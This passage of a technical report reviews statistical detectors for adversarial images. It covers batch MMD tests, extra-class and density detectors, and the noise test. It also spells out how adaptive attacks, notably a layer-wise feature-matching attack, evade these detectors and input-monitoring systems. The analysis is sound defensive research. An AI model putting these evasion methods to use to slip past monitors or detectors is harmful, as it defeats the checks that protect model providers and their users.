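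One remedy is to match the proportions of predicted classes. If the classifier labels 20 of 50 queries as trucks, the defender compares the 50 queries with a reference set in which it also labels 40% as trucks. The permutation test should then reshuffle inputs only within each predicted class, because reshuffling across classes would create differences in proportions that the matched sets can't have. Matching removes most false alarms of this type, but a change in the true class proportions can still slightly alter which misclassified inputs fall under each label. Matching also discards some evidence of attacks, because a targeted attack may produce a sudden flood of inputs with one predicted label.

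Zhou and colleagues tested a mild natural shift by using CIFAR-10.1 photographs as the queries. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.8% of the harmless batches and VD flagged 9.8%, against a nominal 5%. Both detected every PGD batch at 4/255. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, PCD still detected 99.6% of the PGD batches and VD detected 99.9%. They didn't report results for the two statistics combined.

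This is encouraging for small batches full of adversarial images, but larger batches also make the test more sensitive to harmless changes. For example, with about 2,000 images from each collection, MMD-FUSE distinguished CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 in 94% of tests. A defender who uses larger batches to detect attacks diluted among ordinary images will therefore also get more false alarms from changes such as new cameras.

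### Close enough instead of equal

Another approach is to change the null hypothesis. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, test whether the distance between two distributions exceeds a tolerance *t*. Their distance is the norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD), which for a Gaussian kernel is

$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{2+V_P+V_Q}$$

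where V_P and V_Q are the spreads that VD compares. The value lies between 0 and 1. A given MMD counts for more when both distributions are tightly clustered, because such pairs were easier to tell apart in the researchers' experiments.

A permutation test can't set the threshold here. Reshuffling simulates two equal distributions, whereas the new null hypothesis allows them to differ by up to *t*. The researchers instead use the fact that, for a positive distance and large samples, the estimate is approximately normal. With *m* inputs in each set, they reject when it exceeds

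$$t+\frac{\hat\sigma\,z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt m}$$

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of √m times the NAMMD estimate and z is the normal quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05. This limits false alarms only approximately, unlike the permutation test's guarantee for small batches. It also assumes independent inputs.

To choose *t*, the defender can measure the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. Without such a pair, the defender can add noise to clean inputs and set *t* using the largest amount that still seems negligible. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes by how much a network's confidence changed on a newer version of the dataset, and set *t* to one group's shift. With samples of 150, the test, which used no labels, rejected at most about 5% of the time for groups with equal or smaller changes in confidence, and more often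 for groups with larger changes.

They also tried PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 1/255 to 10/255, setting the tolerance at the distance produced by 4/255. With 1,500 images, NAMMD distinguished the stronger attacks better than the ordinary MMD. This experiment grades attacks by size and treats a 4/255 attack as acceptable, so a live detector would have to base its tolerance on harmless changes instead. The sample sizes are also a concern, since their theorem guarantees 80% power at α = 0.05 with about 6,150 inputs in each set when the true distance exceeds the tolerance by 0.1. That is a worst-case figure, but even 1,500 is far more than the 50 queries in a typical USAD experiment.

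A tolerance also lets an attack go undetected if adversarial inputs make up a small enough share of the batch. Suppose a fully adversarial batch has a squared MMD of 0.5 from clean data, and the defender tolerates anything up to 0.005 to allow for changes in the weather. A batch that is 10% adversarial has a squared MMD of 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005. Any smaller fraction falls within the tolerance, and the test won't reliably detect it however much data is collected.

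## From a flagged batch to a single input

An alarm from a batch test doesn't identify the inputs responsible, and the provider still has to decide which queries to answer.

The bakery example shows why evidence of a problem in a group doesn't easily identify the members responsible. Suppose five of today's 25 loaves come from a batch baked 10 g light. The shopkeeper rejects any loaf under 767 g, a rule that wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary loaves. A light loaf falls below that weight only 13% of the time, because 10 g is small compared with the normal variation of 20 g. On average, the shopkeeper rejects one ordinary loaf and only 0.6 light ones.

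A permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee even when the query batch is a single input, but it usually has very little power at that size. Grosse and colleagues tried a kernel two-sample test and other simple outlier tests on single inputs, and found that many of them couldn't handle high-dimensional data with good confidence.

An alarm still helps, because it raises the odds that any given query in the batch is adversarial. Suppose a single-input detector catches 90% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one query in a thousand is adversarial, only 1.8% of the inputs it flags are adversarial. In a batch where one query in five is adversarial, the figure is 82%. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the batch test first and then examining the flagged batches with a single-input detector, which requires a single-input detector that works.

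### An extra output class

Grosse and colleagues added an output to the classifier reserved for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it on its own training data, and gave all the resulting adversarial inputs the new label. They then trained a second network on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs, and evaluated it by attacking it directly. The table gives results for handwritten digits. The few remaining inputs were assigned to their correct class.

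| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Sent to the extra class | Misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | FGSM | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.8% | 16.2% |
| JSMA | FGSM | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 9.6% | 90.4% |

The last row is the worrying one because a defender can't choose which attack to face. Accuracy on clean inputs fell only slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the classifier assigned only about 0.5% of clean digits to the extra class.

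The method did much worse on Android malware. FGSM succeeded about 92% of the time both before and after the change. JSMA also kept succeeding, although it had to alter up to 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues point out that this makes the attack harder, but 5.8 is still a small fraction of the 955 features.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and trained it on their own, stronger attack. It caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against this attacker, catching 70% of the attacks but also flagging 40% of clean images.

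They then attacked the digit detector with full knowledge of it. This took no new technique, because the extra class is one more output of the network and the Carlini–Wagner attack already raises the score of a chosen class above all the others. The attack succeeded every time on the new network, and the average length of the change rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who had only a substitute network, trained on a different half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed against an undefended network.

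The detector can also be a separate network. Gong and colleagues built one that takes pixels as input, and Metzen and colleagues built one that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner merged each detector with its classifier into a single function with one extra output, then defeated both detectors by attacking that function in the same way.

### Comparing one input with clean data

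In principle, other detectors need no examples of attacks. They compute a score for each input and reject the input if that score would be unusual for clean data. One simple choice is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class centre, as in the Mahalanobis detector.

Feinman and colleagues used a density instead. Let φ(x) be the features of input *x*, *t* the class that the classifier assigns to it, and X_t the training inputs of that class. The score is

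$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the detector rejects inputs whose score is too low. This is the average kernel similarity between one query and the clean inputs of its class. For a query batch of one, the biased squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel equals a constant minus twice this average, so ranking single inputs by density is the same as ranking them by their MMD from the class.

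The density detector caught Carlini and Wagner's adversarial digits when their attack wasn't designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so no threshold for flagging low-density images could work. They defeated the detector on digits by adding a penalty for low density to their loss and starting from an existing adversarial image. This raised the average change to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it. The attacker didn't need the defender's reference data, since a density built from a separate 5% of the training set gave the same result.

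The table collects the breaks by attackers who knew the detector.

| Detector | Data | Result when the attacker ignores it | Average change without and with the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra output class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Separate network on pixels | MNIST | 98% accuracy | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| Separate network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
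| Feature density | MNIST | Caught | 2.05 and 3.81 |

Of these four, the density detector hindered the attacker the most, but only on a dataset whose plain background makes defense easier.

Feinman and colleagues' other detector, which randomly switches off units of the network, was harder to defeat. It still detected 60% of the adversarial images when Carlini and Wagner attacked it with their usual merged function. They found that gradient descent made little progress on this loss because the detector's uncertainty score depends on the network's output probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude. They then dropped the merged function and defeated the detector with a different loss.

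### The noise test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, probed inputs by adding random noise. They conjectured that an adversarial perturbation is fitted so closely to one image that the noise partly undoes it. The class scores of an adversarial image should then drift back towards the correct class, while those of a clean image should drift in no particular direction.

Let s_z(x) be the score for class *z*, *y* the class that the classifier assigns to *x*, and η random noise. The noise changes the lead of *z* over *y* by

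$$g_{z}(x,\eta)=\big[s_z(x+\eta)-s_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[s_z(x)-s_y(x)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test subtracts the mean μ of this change for clean images of class *y*, divides by its standard deviation σ, and averages over many draws of noise:

$$\bar g_{z}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_z(x,\eta)-\mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]$$

The detector flags the input if ḡ_z(x) reaches its threshold τ_{y,z} for any class *z* other than *y*. The thresholds limit the false alarm rate on clean images, for example to 1%.

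Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a truck so that "aeroplane" scores 9 and "truck" scores 7. When noise is added to the image, the scores average 8 and 7.5, so "truck" has gained 1.5 on "aeroplane". If noise produces an average gain of 0.1 on clean images of aeroplanes, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardised gain is (1.5 − 0.1)/0.3 ≈ 4.7 and the test flags the image. The class that gained most is also likely to be the correct one.

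PCD also adds noise to each input, but it measures how much the features scatter. The noise test measures the direction in which the features move, because the difference between two class scores depends on the features along a single direction.

Roth and colleagues reported 99% detection of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with under 1% false alarms, and their corrected classifier labelled 92% of the adversarial images correctly. They also reported 99% detection on ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255. Their conclusion that even an attacker who knew about the test couldn't evade it was too optimistic. In the same year, Hosseini and colleagues made adversarial images whose class scores mimic those of clean images, and the test missed nearly all of them. The drift was a by-product of how ordinary attacks work, so an attacker who optimised for stable scores could remove it.

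Later work also perturbs an input and observes the response. In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues proposed the expected perturbation score, which adds noise to an input many times and averages a diffusion model's estimates of the direction in which the density of clean images rises. An MMD then compares this average with the averages for clean images. Zhou and colleagues note that attacks built with diffusion models can defeat this method.

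They also tested perturbation forgery, a single-input detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, against a Carlini–Wagner attack that included a term for evading the detector. The detector caught none of the adversarial images. Under the corresponding attack on their own test, USAD flagged 44.8% of fully adversarial batches of 50 images. The two rates measure different things, since the first is per image and the second is per batch. An attacker who sends a single image faces roughly the first rate, whatever batch test is also running.

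### Ranking the queries in a flagged batch

A defender can also try to divide the batch statistic among the queries. Zhou and colleagues show that VD and PCD can each be written as a sum with one term per query, and they propose examining the queries with the largest terms first.

With a Gaussian kernel, the term for query *j* in VD simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\big(\hat V_Y-\hat V_X\big)\big[(1-a_j)-\hat V_X\big]$$

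where V̂_X and V̂_Y are the estimated spreads of the reference set and the batch, and a_j is the average similarity between query *j* and the other queries. If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the highest-ranked query is the one least like the rest of the batch.

This can identify the wrong input. For example, suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, σ = 1, and the queries at 4 and 5 are adversarial.

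| Batch | Terms in VD, in order |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 1, 4} | 0.040, 0.040, 0.080 |
| {0, 4, 5} | 0.082, 0.041, 0.041 |

In the first batch, the adversarial query ranks highest. In the second, most queries are adversarial and resemble each other, so the clean query at 0 looks like the outlier. The formula can't correct this mistake because it never compares an individual query with the reference set.

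An MMD does make that comparison. On the second batch, its terms are −0.33, 0.30 and 0.30, which is the right order. PCD is an MMD between covariance matrices, so its terms should be safer for this purpose if the attack changes how the features respond to noise. USAD's statistic is a weighted sum of VD and PCD, and the same weights combine their terms into one ranking.

Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to whole batches. A ranking always puts some query at the top, even after a false alarm, and there is no false-alarm rate for rejecting that query. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide which queries a human should review first, but using it to block users automatically would be hard to justify.

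### Repairing the whole batch

A provider can avoid the question of which inputs are adversarial by treating every input in a flagged batch. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, do this with a denoiser, a network that takes in an image and puts out a cleaned version. The defence works as follows:

1. Before deployment, tune the SAMMD kernel to separate clean images from adversarial ones.
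2. Add random noise to adversarial images and train the denoiser on them. Its loss is the MMD between its output and clean images, plus a small penalty when the classifier mislabels the output.
3. In use, compute the MMD between each incoming batch and a set of clean images.
4. If the MMD is below a threshold, send the batch straight to the classifier. Otherwise, denoise every image in it first.

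The threshold is a fixed number chosen on validation data, so the permutation test's exact guarantee doesn't apply. But a false alarm does much less harm here than in a system that discards flagged batches, because the clean images still get an answer.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on the classifier's error rate. Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and A that of adversarial ones, and assume that the attack never changes an input's correct label. Then

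$$\text{error rate on }A\;\le\;\text{error rate on }P+d_1(P,A),\qquad d_1(P,A)=2\sup_B\lvert P(B)-A(B)\rvert$$

where *B* ranges over all sets of inputs. The proof is short. Let *E* be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The two error rates are A(E) and P(E), and their difference can't exceed the largest difference over all sets, which is d₁/2. (The published bound is therefore twice as loose as it needs to be.)

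They argue that an attacker can evade the test only by bringing A closer to P, which lowers the error rate that the attacker wants to raise. The argument holds for d₁, but the defence measures the MMD, and a small MMD doesn't imply a small d₁. The Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 is a counterexample for a pixel kernel. The classifier got 8.5% of clean images wrong, so if the attack always succeeds, d₁ is at least 1.83 out of a possible 2. Yet the squared MMD on pixels was at most about 0.00007. Using features instead of pixels narrows this gap in practice, but no theorem guarantees that a small MMD then implies a small d₁.

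The reported accuracy is high. The CIFAR-10 figures below are for a wide ResNet with a budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels, and purification cleans every input with a generative model. For each rival approach, the table shows the method with the highest accuracy under attack.

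| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Purification | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 42.2% |
| Test and denoiser | 94.2% | 67.5% | 78.6% | 53.9% |

These results require batches of 100 images because clean accuracy was unstable with fewer. Zhang and colleagues mention the expected perturbation score as an option for smaller batches, but consider it slow to compute.

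The test contributes less to robustness than the table might suggest. On CIFAR-10, denoising every batch without the test gave 71.8% accuracy under attack and 85.1% on clean images. Adding the test lowered accuracy under attack by four points but raised clean accuracy by nine, by keeping clean images out of the denoiser.

The test is also a weak point, because an image that passes it goes to a classifier with no other defense. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 53.75% with a threshold of 0.025 and 0.46% with a threshold of 0.030, so the adversarial batches evidently had MMD values between the two. With the chosen threshold of 0.020, an attacker who lowered the MMD by a third would pass the test and defeat the classifier almost completely.

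The published attack doesn't seem designed to evade the test. Its pseudocode moves the images in the direction that *increases* the sum of the MMD and the classification loss, which makes the batch easier to detect. If the code matches the pseudocode, the accuracy figures describe an attacker who tries to defeat the denoiser but not to evade the test. If the sign is only an error in the write-up, the figures are much more informative, because they describe an attacker who tries to do both.

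Results on mixed batches suggest the same gap. With 10% adversarial images, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%. Denoising the whole batch would have given only about 84%, so most of these batches must have passed the test. The clean images then account for about 84.7 of the 91.2 points, so the unprotected classifier got roughly 65% of the adversarial images right. Roth and colleagues' wide ResNet got 2.6% of PGD images right at the same perturbation budget. The classifier probably did better here because the attack targeted the denoiser, which was not applied to these images. An attacker who expected the batch to pass would target the classifier alone, and nearly every adversarial image would fool it.

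### Tramèr's reduction

So many single-input detectors have failed that the problem may be harder than it looks. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Let *D* be a classifier that can also reject an input. Call *D* robust at distance ε on a clean input *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every input within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects. From *D*, build a classifier *C* that never rejects:

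1. Given an input x̂, run *D*. If *D* gives a label, output that label.
2. If *D* rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that *D* does not reject, and output the label of x′. If there is none, guess.

The claim is that wherever *D* is robust at distance ε, *C* is correct on every input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes *x* to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

- If *D* gives x̂ a label, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of *x*.
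- If *D* rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and *D* accepts it. The search may find some other x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from *x* to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so any label that *D* gives x′ is also correct.

*C* is therefore robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of inputs as *D* is at ε. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

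Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. Suppose this detector accepted an input x̂ within ε of *x* and gave it a wrong label. Every input within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x̂ and *x*. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of *x*, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen.

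*C* is impractically slow, since step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or even that it takes as much computation as robust classification. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims of robust detection are plausible. The reduction needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. A detector that implied a far better classifier than any yet built would therefore be a surprising breakthrough, even if that classifier were slow.

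He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy that the paper's figures implied and compared it with that of the best classifier of the time at half the distance. In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied accuracy was higher. The table shows some of the detectors described in this report.

| Detector | Data and distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
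| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra output class | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

The main reason for these implausible figures is that most of the papers tested detection against a few fixed attacks, while a robustness claim covers every input within ε. Some papers did try adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues appeared to withstand adaptive attacks of length 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have replaced a 3 with a real 5.

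Hosseini and colleagues' attack defeated the noise test even though it was one of the two detectors that passed the check (the other was by Jha and colleagues). Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although failing it is still a good reason to be suspicious of a detector.

### How far the result reaches batch tests

Tramèr's proof works for any metric, so it also applies to batches, although Zhou and colleagues treat the result as one about inputs in isolation. A batch of 50 images can count as one large input, with the distance between two batches defined as the largest change to any single image. Suppose a batch test accepts the clean batch and, for every attack within ε, either the test flags the batch or the classifier gets at most *k* labels wrong. The search in the proof then makes at most *k* errors when labelling any batch that an attacker has changed by up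 to ε/2.

How surprising this is depends on *k*. USAD detected every fully adversarial batch of 50 in the PGD experiments at 4/255. Even detecting all such batches under every possible attack would guarantee only one correct label in each accepted batch. The implied classifier would therefore need to label only one image in 50 correctly at 2/255, which would not be a major advance.

A much stronger claim would be that a test catches every batch with ten or more errors. The implied classifier would then get at least 41 of 50 images right, or 82%, at 2/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 85% at that distance, so his check gives no reason to doubt even this claim. USAD is far from meeting it, however, with 35% power against ordinary PGD when ten of 50 images are adversarial. The reduction is less restrictive for batch tests because they allow some attacks to succeed.

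That tolerance disappears once the defender wants to identify single inputs. Suppose a method could pick out every adversarial input in any flagged batch, and no clean ones. To check one photograph, a defender could add it to a batch with enough known adversarial images to get the batch flagged, then see whether the method picks it out. This would be a single-input detector, and if it were robust at ε, Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier robust at ε/2. Against an attacker who can send any input within ε, reliably finding the adversarial inputs in a flagged batch is therefore at least as hard as detecting them one at a time.

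## Attackers who optimise against the test

Most of the attacks described so far against batch tests were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows the test can use gradients against it, just as ordinary attacks use gradients against the classifier. The MMD averages kernel similarities, which change smoothly with the features, and the features change smoothly with the pixels almost everywhere. An attacker with access to the network can therefore compute how a small change to any pixel would affect the statistic. Researchers have trained image generators the same way, by minimising the MMD between generated and real images.

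The squared MMD falls as the queries become more similar to the clean inputs and rises as they become more similar to one another. An attacker who minimises it therefore moves the queries towards the clean inputs and away from one another. In the four-point example, with clean inputs at 0 and 1 and queries at 2 and 3, the estimate was 0.77. Suppose a query fools the classifier as long as it is above 0.5. Moving the queries to 1 and 2 cuts the estimate to 0.04, and both still fool the classifier. Moving them to 0 and 1 would lower the estimate further, to −0.39, but the query at 0 would no longer fool the classifier.

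Passing the test can therefore cost the attacker some successes. With thousands of pixel values to adjust, however, the cost may be small.

### The claim that SAMMD resists attack

Gao and colleagues argued that SAMMD, which applies the MMD to a classifier's features, resists this kind of attack. The defender tunes SAMMD's kernel on part of the data under test, so the attacker can't know the final kernel in advance. They thought an attacker could therefore target only a version with fixed kernel settings, so they attacked that version with PGD and ran the full test on the resulting images.

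| What the attack tried to defeat | Images that fooled the classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier only | 100% |
| Test only | 89.08% |
| Classifier and test | 61.34% |

SAMMD still detected the images from both attacks that targeted it. Gao and colleagues concluded that the test withstands such attacks and that trying to evade it makes the images worse at fooling the classifier.

The joint attack appears to have worked badly, because it fooled the classifier less often than the attack optimised only to evade the test. If both attacks started from the same images, adding the classifier's loss to the objective should have raised the success rate. A better-tuned attack might have been much better at both fooling the classifier and evading the test.

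The argument from retuning is also incomplete. Tuning changes only three numbers, the constant ε₀ and the two bandwidths, while the features come from a classifier that the attacker already has. If adversarial features follow almost the same distribution as clean ones, the test won't detect much difference between them at any bandwidth. The kernel also compares pixels, but pixel comparisons had failed to detect even ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10.

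### Matching a whole batch at every layer

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed an attack that shapes many inputs together. They call it the statistical indistinguishability attack. It chooses the changes Δ to a set of images X₀ by solving

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i\big(X_g,\,X_0+\Delta\big)+\sum_{j}L\big(f(x_j+\Delta_j),\,t_j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\Delta_j\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

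The second sum is the usual loss for a targeted attack, where t_j is the wrong class that the attacker wants for image *j*. The first sum adds up, over the network's *N* layers, the MMD between the altered images and a guide set X_g of clean images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target classes. The weight γ sets how much the attacker cares about evading detection.

This objective is designed to produce the case in which an MMD test on features has no power. Images change class, but the images assigned to each class have the same features as clean images of that class.

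The first version of the attack matched only the layer before the output, the one SAMMD uses. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SAMMD had needed at most 50 images to detect every batch from three standard attacks, including PGD. It detected only 1% of 100-image batches from the new attack. But when Kaya and colleagues ran MMD tests on the earlier layers, they still detected 80% to 100% of the batches at layers up to the 14th of 17.

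When the attack matched the fifth layer, the detection rate there fell to 3%, but a test on the 14th layer still detected every batch. Matching one layer also hid the attack at some similar layers, such as the eighth and 11th, which process images at the same scale and which Kaya and colleagues suggest extract similar features.

Images that are close together at one layer can be far apart at another. To measure this, Kaya and colleagues ranked clean photographs of horses by their distance from each of a set of ship photographs. The rankings at the second and fifth layers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with only 0.16 for those at the second and 14th. An image that moves towards clean horses at one layer may therefore look very unusual at another.

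An older attack by Sabour and colleagues, which moves each image towards the features of one chosen clean image, failed for a related reason. Even when it targeted all layers at once, MMD tests on batches of 100 detected an average of 78% of batches across the layers, and all of them at the best layer. An altered image cannot easily stay close to the same clean image at every layer. Matching distributions is less restrictive, because an image can have different neighbours at different layers. In one example, the new attack altered a photograph of a candle so that the network labelled it a bow tie. The closest clean image showed an orange at the seventh layer, a lampshade at the 12th and a bow tie at the 17th.

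With all the layers included, 97% of the images fooled the ResNet-50. At every layer, MMD tests flagged between 0% and 3% of batches of 100. The next table shows how the weight γ affected the results for SAMMD with batches of 300. The last column multiplies the number of successful images in a batch by the probability that the test misses the batch.

| γ | Attack success rate | Batches flagged by SAMMD | Successful images that escape, per batch |
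| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 240 |
| 32 | 97% | 6% | 274 |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% | 173 |

An attacker who wants the most undetected errors would choose the middle setting, which gives up 3% of the successes and reduces detection almost to the false-alarm rate. Reducing detection further would lose far more undetected errors than it would gain.

The attack also worked on two other networks and on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded with 94% of images against VGG-16, and SAMMD flagged 28% of batches of 300. Against MobileNetV2, it succeeded with all images, and SAMMD flagged 1% of batches. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded every time against all three networks, and SAMMD flagged at most 2% of batches.

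Several of these rates are below 5%, the false-alarm rate that a test at α = 0.05 allows. One possible cause is that the detectors match the predicted classes in the reference set to those in the batch. If the test then reshuffles images across classes, its threshold is too high, and a better-calibrated test might detect somewhat more. But SAMMD had a false-alarm rate of 4% in a larger experiment, so a high threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result.

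### What more data reveals

The attack makes the difference between the distributions small but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 adversarial images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, SAMMD detected 78% of the batches. Against the standard attacks, it detected every batch with no more than 50 test images.

These results give some support to Gao and colleagues' argument for retuning the kernel. With 1,000 test images, the best of the fixed-kernel tests detected only 27% of the batches, even with a higher false-alarm rate of about 8%. Part of SAMMD's advantage may come from retuning, although SAMMD also used twice as many adversarial images in total.

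Either way, the improvement comes too late for a provider that answers queries as they arrive. After 2,000 adversarial inputs with a 97% success rate, the classifier has already given about 1,940 wrong answers. The result is more useful for screening training data.

### Robust classifiers and unknown networks

Kaya and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network. With a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, both their attack and ordinary PGD succeeded on 42% of the images. SAMMD detected every batch of 300 PGD images, but only 37% of the batches from their attack. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased their attack's success rate to 82% and its detection rate to 46%.

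They take this as evidence that the attack can evade tests that use a robust network's features. Adversarial training still helped the defender a great deal, both by reducing the number of successful attacks and by making those that succeeded easier to detect. At the smaller budget, an average of 79 successful images per batch of 300 escaped detection, compared with 274 on the ordinary network.

An attacker who doesn't have the defender's network faces a harder task. In the next experiment, Kaya and colleagues made adversarial images using a substitute network and sent them to a different one. They ran MMD tests on the second network's features, using batches of 100.

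| Network used for the attack | Network under attack | Success rate | Detected at the best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | The same ResNet-50 | 97% | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 46% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 24% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 41% | 94% |
| VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | 46% | 99% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than half, and it lost most of its ability to evade the tests. Matching features in one network doesn't reliably match them in another, even when the two have the same design. A provider that keeps its network's weights secret therefore has an advantage, at least until an attacker finds a method that transfers better.

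The advantage is smaller with small batches. With 50 images, the best-layer detection rate ranged from 19% to 60%, compared with 99% or 100% for PGD images with similar success rates. The defender also can't know in advance which layer will work best. The tests detected between 20% and 58% of batches of 100 when averaged over all layers. In their main experiments, Kaya and colleagues combined the p-values from all layers but did no better than with the best single layer.

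### Other tests and detectors

Kaya and colleagues also tried a classifier two-sample test, but it didn't expose the attack either. With 300 images for training and 300 for testing, it detected at most 6% of the batches at any layer, compared with 7% for the MMD tests. The attack had minimised only the MMD, so this supports the idea that the attack brings the distributions themselves closer together. But 300 images is a small training set for finding a faint difference, and a larger one might have given a different result.

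They also ran the images through four single-input detectors without adapting the attack to any of them. The table shows the percentage of clean images each detector would reject with its threshold set to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. A detector that guesses at random would reject 95% of the clean images.

| Detector | Clean images rejected, PGD | Clean images rejected, new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
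| Feature density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender, a density model for each class | 34% | 92% |
| Noise test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA, which compares neighbours at every layer | 83% | 90% |

All four became nearly useless at this threshold, though JTLA was already poor against PGD. The noise test measures how the class scores respond to random noise. The attack did not account for noise, but matching the features at every layer seems to have removed much of the unusual response as well.

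The same method can hide changes unrelated to misclassification. In one experiment, a classifier two-sample test was trained to detect a change from photographs of Boeing 737s to photographs of Boeing 747s. With 100 photographs of each type, it detected the change every time. After Kaya and colleagues altered the 747 photographs to match the features of the 737s, it never detected the change, even with 300. They also used the method to hide artificial snow in Tiny-ImageNet photographs, which lowered an MMD test's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

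The attack also defeated ReAct, which is designed to detect images unlike those a network has seen in training. When Kaya and colleagues set ReAct to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 19% of the house-number images from SVHN. After the attack changed each colour value in the SVHN images by at most 0.01, ReAct accepted 95% of them.

These tasks are easier for the attacker because there is no classifier to fool. The attack needs only the first part of its objective, so it loses no successes by evading the detector. These tasks also show that an attacker could stop a monitoring system from detecting a change in a model's inputs.

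### The adaptive evaluation of USAD

Zhou and colleagues tested whether USAD and its two components could withstand attacks aimed at them. VD measures how widely the features spread, and PCD measures how they respond to noise. The attack used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to maximise

$$\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,c_i\big)-T$$

where c_i is the correct label of image *i*. *T* is the statistic under attack, which can be VD, PCD or USAD. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector. The table gives the power against ordinary PGD for batches of ten, followed by the power against the adaptive attack.

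| Test | Ordinary PGD, m = 10 | Adaptive, m = 10 | Adaptive, m = 20 | Adaptive, m = 30 | Adaptive, m = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD lost the most power, apparently because an attacker can fairly easily keep the spread of the features close to normal. PCD lost much less, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't easily make the features more stable while still fooling the classifier. The combined test did best, and all three gained power as the batches grew.

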